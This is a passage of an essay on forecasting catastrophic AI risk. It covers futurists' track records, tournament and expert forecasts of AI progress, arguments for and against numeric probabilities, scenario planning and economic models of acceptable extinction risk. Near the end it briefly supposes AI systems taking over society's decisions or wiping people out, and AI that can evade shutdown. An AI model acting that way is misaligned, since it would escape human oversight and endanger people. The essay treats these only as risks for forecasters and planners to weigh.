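For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), the first two groups of volunteers rated predictions for 2009 from a book that Kurzweil published in 1999, using a five-point scale from true to false. The book's predictions for 2019 did worse than those for 2009. Volunteers rated 12% true, 12% weakly true and 52% plainly false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* One failed prediction was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through eyewear.

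The programmer Dan Luu gave the lowest grade, based on the Wikipedia list that an admirer had cited in support of the 86%. Part of the gap exists because Kurzweil graded himself generously, including in his total 12 predictions that were "essentially correct" but a year or two off.

Graders also have to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, which gives a score of 50%, but a grader who treated them as a single prediction would give it 0%. Many of the predictions depend on the same assumption about faster computers, so a list of 172 contains far fewer than 172 independent tests.

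Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance. His readers asked what "chance" could mean here, because there is no standard set of wrong answers for a guesser to pick from. In 2020, one reader suggested that Kurzweil had done fairly well on software, including speech recognition and translation, and badly on hardware and biology. If so, his forecasts about the arrival of AI have been somewhat better than those about what technology would do for the human body.

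### Karnofsky and Luu on the futurists

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that the record of past futurists looked fine. He relied on the research firm Arb, which had collected and graded predictions by the mid-twentieth-century science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Some of the predictions were impressive and others embarrassing. Karnofsky thought the writers had done better than people guessing blindly, but he admitted that this was a judgment call with no clear benchmark.

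Luu disagreed. He took his main sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so he wasn't choosing people whose failures were already famous. All of them had a poor record. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% accuracy and the business author Patrick Dixon at 10%, and found several others too vague to score. The physicist Gerard O'Neill, for example, had predicted in 1981 that many space colonies would exist by about 2010. Linch (2022), who shared Luu's essay on a forum, summarized its verdict as "overall quite bad" and noted that Luu counts the futurists' record as evidence against today's attempts to forecast the distant future.

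Luu blames poor forecasts on a habit of applying one big idea to everything. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year, enough in principle for people to avoid dying of old age. Luu found that the real gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016, 15 years after the original forecast, Kurzweil had moved the date back 18 years, to 2029. Many descriptions of a dramatically good 2050 include very long lives, and this history is a good reason to discount forecasts of them that merely extrapolate a trend.

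The forecasters Luu rates highly knew their subjects well and learned from their mistakes, though he picked them from memory, which he admits may have biased the comparison. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bold ones. Anyone can score highly by predicting no dramatic change, but only until such a change occurs.

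A hit rate therefore can't settle the argument between Karnofsky and Luu. If one in ten of Dixon's predictions came true when other people would have given each a 1% chance, a reader could have learned something from him. But the futurists mostly presented their predictions as things that would happen, and 3% or 10% is a dreadful record for such confident claims. Luu seems right that confident, dated predictions deserve little trust. Neither assessment helps much in judging a person who gives catastrophe a 10% chance, because hardly any of the old futurists used probabilities.

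### The tournament's first 38 answers

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave probabilities, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and in a mathematics competition for school students.

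| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were wrong too, but by less. The four results aren't independent, because they all depend on how quickly language models improved. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, and the results would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. Treated as a single result, they favour it by about 2.5 to 1. The right figure is probably somewhere in between.

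On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which made the experts' forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' in AI but less accurate in climate technology.

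The two groups scored about the same overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them at about the third percentile of the tournament. But individual participants didn't beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Such methods do well when unlikely events don't happen or quantities change slowly, as was the case for many of the questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

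The Institute wanted to know whether the more accurate people were more or less worried about extinction. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the case for low estimates that came from reciprocal scoring, where the people who best predicted others' opinions also gave lower risks, but it doesn't support high estimates either. Little changed on most of the questions in the test, which should, if anything, have favored people who expect the world to stay much as it is, yet they were no more accurate than the others.

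### When experts expect too little of AI

The Institute's newer panel, LEAP, may be repeating the mistake about AI. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, it asked about the longest software task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR. Task length is the time a human expert needs. The record then was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

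The experts' longer forecast looks even more cautious. The median expert gave an even chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, and so does going from 3.4 to 8. So the typical answers imply that AI would take at least three years to repeat the progress it had just made in eight months. Superforecasters expected AI to reach eight hours by 2028. The Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress. That seems likely, although AI's performance on software tasks could improve faster than its effects on the rest of the world grow.

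Someone who has underestimated AI's abilities hasn't necessarily underestimated the harm it will do. Faster progress raises the chances of both extremes, as it did in the forecasts of LEAP's experts and the forecaster in the earlier example. It is therefore a reason to move some probability away from the middling future, but it doesn't show how much should go to each extreme.

The tournament's superforecasters also show how far such a correction could go. According to Hadshar, those who answered a follow-up survey gave a median 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. When assuming AGI by 2070, they gave a 1% chance of human extinction, still half the 2% that experts in the same survey had given without that assumption. The rest of the gap comes from what people think AI would do once it exists, and test scores provide little evidence about that.

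More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, that would be further evidence that the experts were better at forecasting the speed of AI progress. The most useful evidence about harm will come from forecasts of smaller events, which people would survive and could measure. One such question asks how many public health emergencies will each have killed at least 10,000 people by 2030. Both groups expected about two.

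## Choosing between a number, a range and no number

A forecaster who has worked through base rates, chains of steps, surveys and market prices may still think anything from 1% to 30% is reasonable. She can report one figure, report the range, or decline to give numbers. *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) explains that different uses call for different degrees of precision. An insurer setting a premium needs an accurate figure. A government deciding which of two dangers to tackle first may only need to know which is more likely. Organisations planning joint work may only need an upper or lower limit they all accept.

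### The case against numbers

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly how many, so he can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer building a factory for an untried product has no past record to estimate from. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes gave harder examples, including the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years later, and wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had calculated the odds.

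The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case about AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that people will forecast extinction but object to governments acting on the forecasts. A probability can rest on similar past cases, a tested theory or the forecaster's record. Astronomers have a theory for asteroids. They can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has an equivalent for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from a principle of liberal democracy, that a state shouldn't restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On their view, a government that stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download needs a better justification than a forecaster's intuition.

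Narayanan and Kapoor add that even an excellent record wouldn't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true chance of every event, but one never answers below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. Each answers a separate set of questions, with true chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the better forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and a trillion for the Brier score.

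This overstates the problem. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, which is few enough for a large tournament. But most of those questions would have to concern events like rare accidents and freak weather, and skill at forecasting them might not carry over to forecasting AI.

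Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates, since the logarithmic score infinitely penalizes anyone who gives a 0% chance to an event that then happens. But a proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting the average of the probabilities she finds plausible. If she thinks 0.01% and 10% are equally likely to be right, her best answer is about 5%. This is half the higher figure and 500 times the lower one, but it is the right probability to use for a bet.

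They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful either. The reader also thought that policies should do more good than harm if the risk is high. This reply seems fair, because not knowing the risk is as much a reason to doubt confident claims that it is low as confident claims that it is high.

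In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) are more concerned about the values behind the numbers. By Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major inventions would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. Many people would find it strange to put the two together. A single percentage covering both makes a moral judgement look like a measurement, and the problem gets worse when journalists report Ord's one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

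Cremer and Kemp also criticise calculations that multiply a small probability by an enormous value. Bostrom imagines a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will live in the future. On that assumption, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than saving a billion lives today. The estimate of the risk could be wrong by a factor of a billion without changing this conclusion, which comes from the assumed number of future people and the decision to count them all equally.

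Cremer and Kemp propose studying the chance of extinction separately from the question of what would make it bad. This answers much of their own complaint, because people with very different values can discuss the chance that fewer than 5,000 people are alive in 2050. Values still affect the choice of what to study, since somebody has to decide that this event deserves study more than, say, the spread of dictatorship. Cremer and Kemp want a much wider range of people to take part in such decisions.

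### The case for numbers

Deciding whether to spend money on preventing a disaster implies a judgement about its probability, even if nobody states a number. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of the disaster is 0.2%, the programme saves $10 billion on average, which equals its cost. A government that accepts the estimates of cost and effectiveness but rejects the programme as "too speculative" is acting as if the chance were below 0.2%. It may have good reasons to think so, but others can't examine them until it states the figure.

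Words such as "unlikely" can also hide disagreement. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Hickman (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She works for Metaculus, so she has an interest in defending forecasts, but her example is a good one. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some news outlets ran headlines saying it wouldn't, while President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". A reader would have struggled to combine these statements. On Metaculus, the forecast probability rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen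 days before the invasion. However, this question was about the next year, and forecasters had troop movements to watch.

Numbers also let people find mistakes. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic raises her estimate to one in a thousand, and the worrier raises his to 10.2%. His estimate changes less because he had given such an attack an 80% chance, while she had given it 1%.

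But the sceptic's figures contradict one another. A 1% chance of raising her estimate to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 now, ten times her starting figure. If she had said only that the danger was "negligible" and that an attack would make her "more concerned", nobody could have found the contradiction.

Numbers don't guarantee that people understand one another. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if that figure were about a thousand times lower. Still, because Khan gave a number, readers can judge for themselves whether it is optimistic.

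### Grading the methods

The dispute also depends on how good the available numbers are. Beard and colleagues graded ten methods of producing them. Their criteria included rigour, meaning good use of the evidence, and usefulness, meaning how well a method helps people to set policy and explain it.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
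| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Averages that give some experts more weight | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi panels and similar methods | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
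| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Large scientific models, adapted | High | High | Very low | High |

The grades are informal, but one case shows why simple models got low ones. Two groups of researchers used the same model to estimate the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. For AI, every estimate that Beard and colleagues found relied at least partly on opinion.

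Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) replied to them in 2020. In his summary for GCRI, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, he notes that the easier methods tend to give worse results. The table mostly supports him, although weighted averages are hard to produce and still give poor results. He adds that good numbers are hard to produce and often unnecessary. If an action reduces a risk and has no drawbacks, it is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Officials often decide without using the numbers, and may learn more from the analysis behind them.

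Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept that there is a trade-off between quality and ease, but think researchers could easily improve both. In their original article, they suggest that authors write down their reasons and degree of doubt, which takes little effort, yet many don't do it. Beard and colleagues blame worries about reputation, since an author who admits doubt may seem less credible, and one who explains her reasoning makes her mistakes easier to find.

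The two sides differ mainly about how often numbers are needed. Beard and colleagues think people can't set priorities without them, particularly when a technology reduces one risk and increases another. Baum would first ask whether a number could change the decision. That is the right place to start, because it may save months of work. But most actions have drawbacks, and money spent on AI safety can't also pay for vaccines, so the answer will often be yes.

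### Ranges and sets of probabilities

Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, has given his p(doom) as 10–90%. That range is wide, but it rules out both the typical superforecaster's estimate of well below 1% and Yudkowsky's of above 95%. It can also be precise enough to act on. Someone who gave the $10 trillion disaster a 10–90% chance would support the $10 billion programme, because the whole range is above 0.2%. But the range wouldn't help them decide on a measure that was worthwhile only if disaster was more likely than not.

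People often misread ranges. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate that the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the chance by 2050 would be between about 0.02% and 82%. Readers who want a single number may take the midpoint, 3.5% a year. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 0.08%, some 40 times lower, and readers can't tell from the range alone which to prefer.

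Rowe and Beard conclude that a high upper limit is a reason to pay more attention to a danger, while other readers take such a wide range to mean that experts know too little for the danger to matter. Rowe and Beard are right if evidence supports the upper limit. If the limit only reflects a lack of research, the same reasoning could make any unstudied danger look important.

Some philosophers and economists argue that a reasonable person may have no single probability. Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. If they had a single probability for each colour in the second urn, both would have to be below 50%, but the two must add up to 100%. Keynes described a similar pair of urns in 1921, and Daniel Ellsberg made the puzzle famous in 1961.

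A set of probabilities, called an imprecise probability, can represent such a state of mind. A person might give catastrophe every probability from 10% to 90% at once and revise each by Bayes' theorem. If she learns something that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, her range moves to about 25–96%. If she starts out completely open-minded, with every value from 0% to 100%, no evidence will ever narrow her range.

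A range of probabilities gives clear advice when one option is best at every value in it. When the values disagree, a decision-maker needs another rule, and a common one is to judge each option by its worst case. For AI, that rule can support either continuing development or stopping it. The worst case for continuing is that AI kills everyone, and the worst case for stopping is that people lose a technology that would have prevented some other disaster. The decision-maker still has to judge how seriously to take each possibility, which she was trying to avoid by using a range.

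A forecaster can also keep a single number and say how far new evidence would move it. Suppose two people both give a 10% chance of catastrophe. One has studied the subject for years, and a bad test result would double her odds, raising her estimate to 18%. The other has barely thought about it, and the same result would multiply his odds by 20, raising his estimate to 69%. They would accept the same bet today, but a government that shared his view would have more reason than one that shared hers to pay for the test before making an expensive commitment.

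Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which uses separate terms for how likely something is and how confident its authors are. "Likely, with low confidence" means that the judgement rests on thin or conflicting evidence. For someone deciding what to research, it is more useful to know which evidence would change the estimate and by how much, which these terms don't show.

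### Futures without weights

Scenario planners describe several futures in detail and deliberately give them no probabilities. The oil company Shell popularized the method. Before the 1973 oil crisis, its planners had asked managers to imagine a sudden rise in oil prices. If the planners had given the crisis a 10% chance, managers might have ignored it.

The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, used this approach in *Work/Technology 2050* (2019), which describes three versions of the world in 2050. In the first, which mixes good and bad outcomes, countries adopt new technology unevenly and large companies outgrow government control. In the second, governments fail to prepare for advanced AI, and mass unemployment leads to political turmoil. In the third, governments prepare early, a guaranteed income supports people and many choose their own work. The Project used the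 scenarios to ask what governments, businesses and schools should do now.

The three stories look like middling, catastrophic and dramatically good futures, but the second doesn't require a large share of humanity to die, so it would count as middling under most definitions of catastrophe. None of the three includes extinction. A reader who gave each a one-in-three chance because there are three of them would be treating the choice of stories as evidence of how likely each one is.

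*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under researchers' direction, recommends treating AGI much as military planners treat a war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. The report also suggests choosing in advance which events should lead officials to revise their plans, such as AI systems completing, on their own, software projects that last several weeks, or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

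Scenarios without probabilities work well for testing a plan. If a proposed law would help in all three of the Millennium Project's futures, nobody needs to know which is most likely. But scenarios alone don't determine how much to spend preparing for each. A planner who divides a budget equally among three dangers is weighting them equally, even if she says she hasn't weighted them.

In 2001, climate scientists argued in the journal Nature about whether to assign probabilities to emissions scenarios. The IPCC had published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to say which were more likely. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected that policymakers need to know the chance of dangerous warming and would make up their own odds if experts gave none. He also found that the chance of passing a given temperature depended heavily on which scenarios he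 included and how he combined them with climate models.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences don't transfer easily to societies. Future emissions depend on people's choices, and nobody can rerun the century to measure how often they would choose coal. They feared that subjective odds would replace real uncertainty with a false appearance of expert knowledge.

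Later events supported Schneider's prediction. Within weeks, two other scientists published a probability range for warming that treated the scenarios as equally likely. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained, also in Nature, that researchers and journalists had often presented the highest-emissions scenario in a later set as "business as usual", although it had become increasingly implausible.

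Grübler and Nakicenovic still had a point about choices. A government deciding whether to cut emissions needs to know how much warming to expect if it does and if it doesn't, not the odds that it will. The IPCC now gives a range of warming for each emissions path. Forecasters can do the same for AI by giving one probability of catastrophe if companies build it as fast as they can and another if governments slow them down. Someone who wants an overall probability for 2050 also has to estimate how likely each policy is.

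### How exact the number has to be

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) works out how much risk of extinction might be worth accepting for faster growth, and when society should stop the rapid progress of AI. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society can stop at any time, which ends the growth and the risk but lets people keep what they have gained. He assumes that people value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption.

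At the start, another year of AI raises consumption by 10% and brings a loss equal to 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, so it is worth continuing. As people grow richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the loss reaches 10%, the gain no longer exceeds it, and society should stop.

How soon that happens depends on the multiplier from the interest-rate formula. With a multiplier of 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. With 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and with 3, an eighth.

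| Multiplier | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

Economists consider all three multipliers plausible, yet the risk that society should accept ranges from one in three to about one in 40 depending on which is used. Every row uses the same yearly risk of 1%, which is close to what Hubinger's 10% within a decade implies. In this model, learning how people feel about risk would therefore help more than refining the 1% to 1.1%.

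The model also has a cut-off that doesn't depend on the multiplier. If the yearly risk is above 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%, even the first year isn't worth the risk. An adviser who is sure that the yearly risk is between 2% and 5% doesn't need a better estimate, because that whole range is above the cut-off, but she does need one if her range is 0.5% to 3%.

With a multiplier above 1, no amount of wealth can raise well-being past a ceiling. If the multiplier is 2, a year of life is worth 6 of Jones's units today and 7 with infinite wealth. People who would otherwise stay as rich as they are now should then accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction, even in exchange for infinite wealth.

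Longer lives change the result because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does. Someone who expects to live 40 more years and cares only about how long she lives would accept up to a 50% risk of immediate death for the chance to live 80 more.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare futures in which AI takes over the main decisions in society. In the best, it shares human goals and makes everyone rich. In others, it wipes people out, immediately or later. They find that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction. If the risk couldn't be eliminated, the planner might prefer not to develop such AI at all. That preference can change only if well-being has no upper limit, so that enough wealth can make up for any risk. Even then, the planner would pay a lot for safety.

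Even a low probability can justify a large sacrifice, as rough arithmetic with Jones's figures shows. Someone who expects to live 40 more years, each worth six years' consumption, should be willing to give up about 2.4 years' consumption to remove a 1% risk of dying (0.01 × 40 × 6). This counts only her own life, so it doesn't depend on Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁴ future people.

But if a safety programme removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would be worth about nine days' consumption to her. She therefore needs to know how large the risk is and how much the programme would reduce it, and most published estimates don't cover the reduction. Both models also have a single planner for the whole world. If one government stopped AI development while others continued, it would lose the growth but might still face the risk from other countries' AI.

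### What a usable estimate states

The forecaster who gave 21.8%, 9.8% and 68.4% for the three futures could make her 9.8% much more useful by stating:

- the event and its threshold, such as "at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years";
- the deadline, and whether the deaths or only their cause must come before the end of 2050;
- her assumptions, including the 60% chance that transformative AI arrives and how strictly she expects governments to regulate it;
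- her probabilities for the dramatically good and middling futures, with a definition of each;
- a range, such as 4–20%, and whether it covers her own changes of mind, disagreement among experts or something else;
- how she reached the figure, and how far she adjusted it towards other people's, so that nobody counts the same opinion twice;
- what would change her mind and by how much, for instance "20% if testers find by 2030 that AI can evade shutdown, which I think has a one in four chance, and about 6% if they don't";
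- the decision that the estimate is meant to inform, and how far the decision would change the risk.
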